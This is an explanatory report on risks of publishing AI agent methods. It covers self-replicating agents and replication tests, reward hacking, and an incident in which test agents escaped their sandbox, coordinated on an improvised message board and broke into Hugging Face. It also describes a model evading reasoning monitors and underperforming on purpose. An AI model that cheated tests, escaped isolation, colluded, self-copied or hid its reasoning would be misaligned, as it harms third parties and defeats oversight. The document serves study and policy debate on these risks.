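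Banks and card companies can freeze the accounts that pay for an agent's model and server. They have much less power over cryptocurrency, although its transactions often leave a public trail. They also can't easily tell a runaway agent from one whose owner has legitimately let it spend money, and more owners may soon allow this. AISI classified more than 1,000 public connections between models and financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new connections increasingly let the model carry out transactions itself.

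Finally, defenders could in principle use a flaw in a popular scaffold to disable agents that nobody controls. This control is unreliable because a runaway agent could install a fix for the flaw, which the maintainers would rightly release to protect law-abiding owners.

### Agents that copy themselves

The hardest agent to control would be one that copied its own files to another machine and started a second instance there. A writer called such agents "personality self-replicators" in an online post in March 2026. Others had raised the possibility earlier, including researchers at AISI, who built RepliBench to test the skills an AI system would need to copy itself.

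An owner might ask her agent to start a copy of itself on a server she rents. This is harmless while she supervises both, but it becomes dangerous if she stops paying attention or if the copy starts defrauding people where nobody is watching.

Copying an agent is much easier than copying a model, because it takes only the agent's small text files and a free scaffold. The copy can run without the model's weights, which the developer guards, as long as some company keeps answering its requests to the model. It also needs somewhere to run and a way to pay, which are harder to arrange than moving the files.

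Once agents could copy themselves without help, something like evolution could follow. Agents edit their own files, so the copies would soon differ. Agents that lasted longer and made more copies would become more common, whether or not they had anything resembling a real personality. Because agents can solve problems, they might also deliberately change their copies to help them survive. The model would still limit what any of them could do. The post's author also expected that many such lineages might die out, as most do in nature.

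The author compared the likely harm to that of computer viruses: fraud, spam, and stolen computing power. A model that could steal and run its own weights would probably be capable enough to make a takeover a real danger, but an agent needs much less ability to copy a few text files. Even so, viruses are expensive and persistent. In 2021, authorities in eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop the malicious program Emotet, but it was spreading again within a year. The comparison might also fail as models improve, because a more capable agent could run its own model without depending on anyone.

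The post recommended that companies prepare before such agents appear. Hosts should plan how to find servers that call language models frequently and watch them for signs of danger. Model providers should work out how to recognise and block requests from self-copying agents. Payment firms should consider how to detect agents among their customers and when to demand stronger proof of identity. The post also recommended testing whether agents can find hosting, pay for it and keep running for a week, and how often they try.

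These measures can shrink a population of self-copying agents without catching every one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy lasts 20 days and tries to copy itself once a day, and that 10% of attempts succeed. Each copy then leaves two successors on average. If hosts cut a copy's life to 12 days, it leaves 1.2 successors. If payment checks cut the success rate to 8% instead, it leaves 1.6. The population grows in both cases, but with both measures in place, each copy leaves 0.96 successors and the population shrinks. That margin is narrow, and selection would favour the copies best at evading the measures, which is a good reason to act while there are few copies.

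### Objections to the threat

One commenter objected to the name because "persona" usually means a character that a prompt and a model's weights produce together, and preferred to call an OpenClaw agent a "scaffolded system". The author replied that this term would include the model and the scaffold, neither of which the agent has to copy. But the objection matters in practice because much of an agent's behaviour comes from its model's training, so a copy that switched to another company's model might act quite differently from its parent.

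Other commenters thought present agents were too limited. One who ran an OpenClaw agent said it was passive and often asked for permission even to do what its owner wanted. The same commenter said it needed an expensive frontier model, and that such models did not tend to spread themselves. Another said websites' checks for automated visitors still stopped many agents, and expected a series of failed attempts that would give defenders time to learn.

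The objection about expensive models has weakened quickly. The OpenClaw owner named Opus 4.6 as the kind of model an effective agent needed, and expected open-weight models to reach that level in six to nine months. GLM-5.2 reached it sooner on CAISI's cyber tests. Cyber skill isn't the same as staying reliable for weeks, so this result doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could keep a population of agents running.

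Some commenters instead found the post too reassuring. They argued that agents that could switch between companies, or fall back on an open-weight model, might be impossible to shut down even if no single agent was very capable. The author agreed that a varied population of agents would be much harder to stop, but was unsure one would emerge. He or she put the chance of serious harm in 2026 below 20%, excluding frauds that people start.

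### What tests have found

RepliBench covers obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. Its tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. AISI reports results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time.

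AISI still judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions. The test tasks were simplified, and in a real attempt a model would have to complete several in a row undetected. The best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install a copy of themselves and keep it running. AISI also found no evidence of models spontaneously trying to replicate. An agent that rents access to its model could skip obtaining the weights, but it would still have to keep its copy running.

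In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer on a controlled network and install a working copy of a model and its scaffold there. The closed models couldn't copy their own weights, so they installed an open-weight Qwen model instead. The table shows how often the new copy worked.

| Model | Weights | Success, leaving out refusals | Success, counting refusals as failures |
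|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 33% | 27% |

In a separate run, Qwen3.6-27B copied itself through a chain of machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in under three hours, with no human help after the first instruction. Air and colleagues then stopped the experiment. Shutting down such a chain in the real world would require several countries to co-operate.

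The test was easy in important ways. Each target had one simple flaw, no other defences, and login details that real web applications rarely expose. The agents knew which computer to attack, and it had the powerful processors a model needs. Jamieson O'Reilly, the security tester who found exposed OpenClaw control panels, compared such environments to "soft jelly" in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. He also thought that sending about 100 gigabytes across a company's network for each copy would attract attention. According to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*, a simulation based on the results produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, but it assumed an unlimited supply of equally weak targets.

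Smaller models would reduce the need for powerful computers. In October 2026, Anthropic reported experiments on whether models could spread through poorly secured household devices, such as cheap television boxes. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but struggled to complete the sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some security steps. Anthropic projected that small models could replicate on their own by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

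Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) reports that Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in the work. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility deserved attention but said nobody yet knew how likely it was.

A review published the same month, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates the evidence for autonomous replication as speculative. It counts RepliBench as weak evidence against the ability and another 2025 study as weak evidence for it. Neither showed an AI system replicating for long without help while finding resources and avoiding detection. Air and colleagues' experiment fills part of that gap because it combined the break-in with the copying, but their agents did not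 have to find their own targets or get past real defences.

There is also little sign of agents copying themselves outside tests. O'Reilly knew of no case in which malicious software had spread by copying a language model from one machine to another. SecurityWeek describes the closest recent result, an Anthropic experiment in which three Claude agents with conflicting goals used self-replicating malware against one another. The agents didn't copy themselves, but the experiment shows that agents may release self-replicating software without being asked to.

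### Whether the method or the model is the stronger lever

Restricting access to models does more to prevent deliberate misuse and runaway agents than keeping protocols secret. Air and colleagues ran all their closed models in the same custom scaffold, and moving from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 raised the success rate from 6% to 81%. They ran their open-weight models in public, general-purpose scaffolds that nobody had adapted to the task. Keeping a specialised protocol secret would not have prevented any of these results, but keeping the Qwen weights private would have prevented the open-weight ones and allowed a company to refuse the requests.

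The method still matters where it removes a specific obstacle. Many of the Qwen agents broke into the target but then failed to set up the copy, and Air and colleagues think a better scaffold could help with that step. Detailed public advice on keeping unsupervised agents running could therefore add more risk than another general guide to building them, especially while models still do this poorly.

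Model companies can do much less about accidents. An agent that deletes its owner's files may be using its model in a way the company permits, and the company can't see whether the owner kept a backup. The protocol's default settings are probably a better way to prevent these harms, provided that people who copy the protocol keep them.

Companies must also choose to use the control they have. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy once included autonomous replication in its thresholds for stronger safeguards, but the 2026 version removed it. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category that no longer delays a release.

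How much model makers can do after a dangerous method is published also depends on which models can run it. If only closed models can run it well, their makers can still intervene and partly correct the mistake of publishing it. Once an open-weight model can run it, the remaining defences are hosts, payment firms and better-secured computers. Someone about to publish such a method should therefore test it on the best open-weight model first, and remember that a stronger one may be only months away.

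## The dispute over publishing agent methods

In August 2023, ARC Evals had to decide how much to publish about its tests of four agents. It could use the results to warn companies and governments about what agents might soon do, but the details could also help readers build better agents. The group withheld its transcripts and detailed notes, even though it thought including them would probably have been safer.

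ARC Evals explained why it had not published a fuller report in a note on the risks of its own work. Its best guess was that a fuller report would have reduced risk overall and done relatively little to advance dangerous capabilities, and it thought most people with a stake in the decision would have approved. But some of the people who reviewed a draft for such risks had significant concerns. There had also been little public discussion, and the group considered its own analysis to be at an early stage, so it chose caution "for the time being".

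ARC Evals said it might release the material once the risk was clearly minimal or a more detailed analysis justified it. Meanwhile, safety researchers could ask for access, and the group would share some of the material with AI companies and policymakers.

The group based its view on an essay by Paul Christiano, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. Its staff disagreed about the essay but on average were sympathetic to it, though less confident than Christiano. Three years later, some of his premises can now be checked.

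### Christiano's argument

Christiano wrote the essay at the group's request but spoke only for himself. He was mainly concerned with the risk of AI systems taking over from humans, not with fraud or accidents.

He thought agents were an unusually safe way to build powerful AI. An agent like Auto-GPT pursues a goal through separate steps that a person could read and would probably approve. Someone who asks such an agent to book a trip can see that it plans to compare fares and then buy a ticket, and can object before it pays. A larger model might reach the same result through internal calculations that nobody can follow. Better scaffolds also let people get the same useful work from a weaker model, and he considered weaker models less likely to deceive their makers.

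Christiano also worried about an overhang. Companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models, and if they spent only millions on agents, a small extra investment could later cause a sudden large jump in ability. He thought improving agents early would use up the easy improvements and slow progress later. He guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later, and he was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days.

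Christiano thought days gained later would be worth more than days lost now, because researchers would have more dangerous systems to study and governments would be more attentive. If a day lost now returns *r* days later, and each later day is worth *v* times as much as a day now, the trade breaks even when *r* × *v* = 1. If later days are worth twice as much, getting back half a day exactly cancels the loss, and getting back 0.9 days makes the gain 1.8 times the loss. Christiano thought a later day was probably worth twice as much for technical research and possibly far more for policy, so he leaned towards seeing the trade as a good one.

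The largest benefit he claimed was a better understanding of what AI systems can do. Developers who underestimate their models take too few precautions, and governments respond mainly to evidence of dangerous abilities. He believed a realistic improvement in understanding could cut risk by tens of percent. He made a "wild guess" that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were five to ten times as large as the harm from faster progress.

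That ratio doesn't apply to agent-building protocols, because it concerns information about what AI systems can do, not instructions for making them do more. Christiano was "ambivalent" about improving the design of agents. He tentatively guessed that the effect was positive, but he would have strongly discouraged anyone from speeding up agents for the sake of safety, partly because other researchers would make the same improvements anyway. He supported sharing small design improvements when they were hard to separate from test results. His argument is therefore much stronger for publishing a test report that describes its scaffold than for publishing a protocol that contains only instructions.

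### Cheating agents and the Hugging Face breach

Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task in a way its designers did not intend, like a student who copies the answer sheet. In 2023, it seemed to Christiano that agents could reach human-level usefulness "before we start seeing any serious form of reward hacking".

By June 2026, agents were cheating often enough to make measurements unreliable. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a ReAct scaffold and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested that way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts.

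| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust and notes that the prompts in a scaffold can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

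Whether this refutes Christiano depends on what counts as human-level usefulness. If the standard is as demanding as fully automating AI research, the cheating came first, because METR didn't believe the model could do that.

A month later, reward hacking did damage outside a test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents in an internal test of hacking skills escaped their isolated environment, communicated through a message board they improvised, and broke into the systems of the model-sharing company Hugging Face. A main reason was that they were looking for the answers to their test. Of the tasks they discussed on the board, 93% came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

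Most of the agents had already found the answer by cheating, so the break-in didn't raise their scores. They went ahead with it because they wrongly believed that the scoring program also checked how they had found the answer.

Christiano's reasoning may have failed because agents changed. He had in mind a model that chose each step by guessing what a person would do, and he expected more trouble from systems trained as a whole to achieve a result. Developers have since trained models that way to act as agents. OpenAI found that complex cheating became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the model behind the breach, and that the training reinforced it. Christiano's claim could still be true of the agents he described in 2023, but a protocol's author can't choose how a company trains the model that a reader will use.

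### Whether anyone reads the steps

The breach partly supports Christiano's point about readable steps. The agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One noted that it was attacking an outside company, perhaps without authorisation, and then went ahead. But OpenAI had not turned on the programs it uses to check such reasoning. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate comes from the company whose safeguards failed, and which had used hindsight to improve its monitoring for the investigation.

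People also failed to act on what they saw. An internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand its significance. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt said AI-written analysis often missed key details or was wrong, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Fortune takes this as a reason to doubt OpenAI's plan to have models monitor other models' reasoning. But a model that can't explain a complicated incident might still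 notice that an agent is breaking into another company, so Greenblatt's complaint doesn't settle how well such monitors detect misbehaviour.

Models' written reasoning may also be getting less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, has more control over its written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors, the model could underperform on purpose without detection and sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. The news site Forkast attributes a loss of readability to "recurrent depth", a design in which the model does more of its processing internally. It also reports that a measure of the model's control over its reasoning rose from 16.1% to 60.9%.

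Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks. METR had warned about this combination in June. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour partly reassuring, because a company that catches cheating would probably catch worse things too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR wrote, they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that told Astra to evade, so better behaviour is still a plausible explanation for the fewer flags, but a monitor that reads reasoning can't easily distinguish better behaviour from evasion.

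This makes readable steps a weak safeguard for someone who copies a protocol. The steps would help only if the copier watched the agent, which OpenAI failed to do with far more staff, and if the text revealed what the agent was doing.

### What is left of the case for openness

The overhang argument has also become weaker, because people no longer neglect agents. Zaninotto (2026), in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, audited 246 open-source projects containing scaffolds for programming agents. The three most popular each had more than 240,000 stars on GitHub. Christiano wrote in a footnote that early progress gives back more time in neglected areas, and that the amount could even be negative in areas with heavy investment. By his reasoning, publishing one more scaffold probably gives back less time now than it did in 2023. Nobody can check whether the early spread of agents gave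 back half a day for every day it took away, because nobody has seen what would have happened without it.

His case for sharing information about capabilities has held up better. He warned that even careful developers could fail if they wrongly assumed a model couldn't get around human control, and OpenAI's response to the early signs fits that warning. METR has since documented dozens more incidents of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let outside researchers investigate the worst. Companies could do both without publishing instructions for building an agent.

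The breach is poor evidence about publishing protocols. OpenAI's agents ran mainly on an internal model in a private test, so keeping public scaffolds secret would not have prevented it. In a later experiment, OpenAI ran the same kind of test with the scaffold and standing instructions from its public products, and the models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Publishing a cautious scaffold could therefore prevent some harm, provided that the people who copy it keep it intact and their models respond to it in the same way.

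### Publishing the test without the agent

The commenter who advised Thomas Broadley to publish his tests without his agent thought this would keep most of the benefits. Companies could measure their own models, and researchers could build agents that refuse dangerous tasks, without anyone publishing a better scaffold.

Others think tests are more dangerous to publish than agent methods. In a later online discussion about measuring whether models can do science, one participant argued that a hard, meaningful test speeds up AI progress more than a simple scaffold, because developers can use it to see which approaches work. The researcher running the project replied that nobody can choose the right safety measures without knowing what models can do.

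In the Hugging Face breach, some agents reached the internet and then read the published paper and code for the test they were taking. The code made it easy to work out the answers, and the scoring rules gave the agents a reason to keep attacking. A group that publishes a test should therefore at least keep some of the tasks and answers private.

### How much safety has to gain

Broadley had thought that better scaffolds would speed up safety research and dangerous progress about equally. One reader replied that this was "not good enough" because safety research is behind and has to catch up.

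If a published method speeds up dangerous systems and safety research equally, it can't make late research arrive on time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous systems are 10 years away and the research needed to control them will take 12. If the method makes both go 25% faster, the systems arrive after 8 years and the research is ready after 9.6, which is still too late. Publication can also make other safety measures late if the method doesn't speed them up. A law that takes nine years to pass, for example, would have been in time without the method but would now be a year late.

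This test is hard to apply because few publishers can predict who will use their work. It also concerns the race between safety research and powerful AI, but a protocol that stops agents from deleting their owners' files could be worth publishing even if it advanced neither.

*Cyborg software should be open*, a draft post about tools that help people read, think and write with AI, argues that such tools pass the test. According to the post, safety research involves a lot of reading and writing, while work on more powerful AI is mostly coding, which already has good tools. The post argues that open tools would also reduce "discourse lag", the extent to which public debate underestimates AI. With poor interfaces, people see only part of what a model could help them do, so they worry too little. The post defines the lag as the model's ability multiplied by the difference between how much the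 best possible interface would amplify it and how much current interfaces do.

A commenter thought that people who learn how powerful AI is are more likely to build it than to fear it, and that one reckless builder could cause a catastrophe. The post's author replied that a hidden overhang would eventually burst anyway, and the world would have had no time to prepare. The commenter agreed that it would burst but wanted to delay it.

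The author then conceded that good tools let people experiment, and that their discoveries can end up in the models themselves, as chain-of-thought prompting did in OpenAI's o1. The author also came to think that an open tool should favour safety research so heavily that no careful calculation is needed to show it. Few general-purpose agent protocols would meet that standard. The original argument was also about tools that a person directs at every step, so it was never a strong case for publishing autonomous agents.

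### The unilateralist's curse

Even if every group that knows a dangerous method means well, one of them may publish it by mistake. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show how quickly the risk grows with the number of groups. Suppose that publishing would do more harm than good, and that each of *N* groups independently has a probability *p* of wrongly concluding otherwise. The probability that at least one publishes is

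1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If ten groups each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does so is 65%. With 20 groups, it is 88%. This can happen even if no group is reckless or selfish, because the group that most overestimates the benefits decides for everyone.

The groups can reduce the problem by sharing their reasoning before they decide. If they can't talk, each can require stronger evidence before publishing, on the assumption that the others have probably decided not to publish. In the paper's example, two groups should publish only if they estimate the benefit at 0.54 or more, where 1 is the typical size of an error in their estimates. With four groups, the threshold rises to about 1. Groups can also follow a rule, such as publishing only if a majority of those able to publish would vote for it.

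ARC Evals was more cautious than the majority rule requires. It withheld a fuller report because some reviewers objected, even though it believed that most of the relevant people would have approved. Bostrom and colleagues warn that groups will withhold too much if any one worried person can veto a release. However, ARC Evals had only guessed at the majority's view, and it could still publish later.

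The 65% figure depends on the groups making independent mistakes. Groups that read the same forums and consult the same experts will often make the same mistakes, and if they always agreed, the chance would stay at 10%. The curse also matters little for an ordinary scaffold, because somebody has already published one, but much more for a method only a few groups know, such as a reliable way to keep unsupervised agents running for months.

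Some critics think the "curse" has done more good than harm. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* relies on Bostrom and colleagues' concession that their principle might not have improved history. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies discouraged independent action so strongly that some extra recklessness may have helped. The second reply may no longer apply to scientists, who now win prizes for being first.

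*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues more narrowly that acting alone doesn't inevitably bring the curse, because a rational group can allow for it. Bostrom and colleagues would agree, but they doubt that real people can do the calculation. A group also needs some idea of how many others know the method, which is hard to get when people keep dangerous methods secret.

### From caution to open tools

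Safety organisations have since become much more willing to publish their methods. Broadley's agent was published with METR's testing materials. In April 2024, the UK government's AI Security Institute released Inspect, its software for testing models, which includes tools for writing prompts and letting models use other programs. That November, a year after Broadley had hesitated to share scaffolds, the institute offered a bounty for new tests and agent scaffolds that would help it assess dangerous capabilities. A week later, it released dozens of tests.

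AISI had a good reason to pay for scaffolds, because a tester with a weak one may wrongly conclude that a model is harmless. But a scaffold that helps a tester draw out a dangerous ability can help anyone else who has it do the same, so paying for a scaffold doesn't imply that AISI should publish it.

In 2026, large companies began campaigning for openness too. Much of their campaign was about open weights, and evidence that supports releasing weights may not support releasing methods.

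| Date in 2026 | Release or campaign | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| By June | Hawk, METR's platform for running large numbers of tests | Methods |
| 24 July | Open letter asking the US government not to ban open-weight models | Weights |
| 27 July | Open Secure AI Alliance, formed to build open tools for cyber defence | Methods, but partly argued from access to models |
| August | DeepSeek Harness, a scaffold from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek | Methods |
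| 28 September | Nvidia Open Agent Safety Platform, for confining agents | Methods, specifically safeguards |

The July campaign followed directly from the Hugging Face breach. Leading American models had refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, according to *Use of Chinese AI to stop rogue OpenAI agent sparks concerns* (2026), a Reuters report reprinted by ChinaTechNews. Its co-founder Clement Delangue concluded that "secrecy is not the answer". The consultant Lukasz Olejnik said that restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models.

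Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta signed the letter, and that OpenAI and Google joined after it came out. Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he had never supported a ban on open weights but wanted the government to test every model above a certain level of ability, open or closed, before release.

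Hugging Face's experience is a reasonable argument for giving defenders a model that will comply with their requests. It is weak evidence about protocols, because the company lacked such a model, not instructions for building an agent. The signatories also had commercial reasons to oppose a ban.

Releases of agent methods vary considerably. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions that at least one government unit uses Hawk, so publishing it let another safety team share the work. DeepSeek's scaffold is general-purpose, and developers can extend it with plug-ins. InfoQ's *The Open-Sourcing of DeepSeek Harness* (2026) describes a log that the scaffold adds to but never overwrites, which could help an owner see what an agent did.

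Nvidia's platform has the clearest case for openness, because it is meant to restrain agents rather than make them more capable. It puts barriers outside the model's software, where an agent should find them harder to bypass, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to restrain rogue AI agents* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presents this kind of engineering as an alternative to regulation. But a criminal who wants an agent to attack other people has no reason to install the platform.

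### Redaction, delay and vetted access

A publisher who doubts that full release is safe can remove the dangerous details, delay publication, or share the details only with selected people. Redaction works only if the missing part is hard to recreate, and Broadley's agent matched ARC's results without the redacted part. Redaction can also exclude people who would have found a mistake, as it did in the botulinum case.

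Redacting late can be worse than not redacting. Lewis and colleagues warn that a public dispute over whether to withhold something draws attention to it and shows misusers which approaches experts consider dangerous. They advise researchers to think about the hazard before starting work and to weigh the worst plausible outcome. They thought at least limited disclosure might be justified for the toxin, because even states had struggled to spread such poisons widely. They set a higher bar for disclosing a 2001 experiment in which a modified mousepox virus killed vaccinated mice, since the same idea applied to smallpox could threaten civilisation. Publishing notes on keeping an uncontrolled agent running would face a similarly high bar.

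Delaying publication makes sense when somebody will use the time. For example, maintainers can fix an unsafe default, or the publisher can test the method on newer models. ARC Evals in effect chose to delay, since it later released the transcripts.

Vetted access lets some defenders benefit while keeping most misusers out, and ARC Evals used it with safety researchers. OpenAI did something similar with its models when it admitted Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, but only after the attack. In the Reuters report, the analyst Shrenik Kothari argued for more of this "controlled capability allocation" instead of refusing everyone. Vetted access would be useful in an emergency only if providers had approved defenders in advance, including small organisations that no AI company has heard of.

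Limiting access to approved users works better for models than for methods. OpenAI can watch how an approved customer uses a model and close the account if something goes wrong, but a researcher who receives a protocol can keep it indefinitely. One careless or dishonest recipient is enough to make it public. Each additional recipient therefore raises the chance of a leak, much as each additional group worsens the unilateralist's curse. If each of 50 recipients had an independent 1% chance of leaking the protocol, the chance of a leak would be about 39%.
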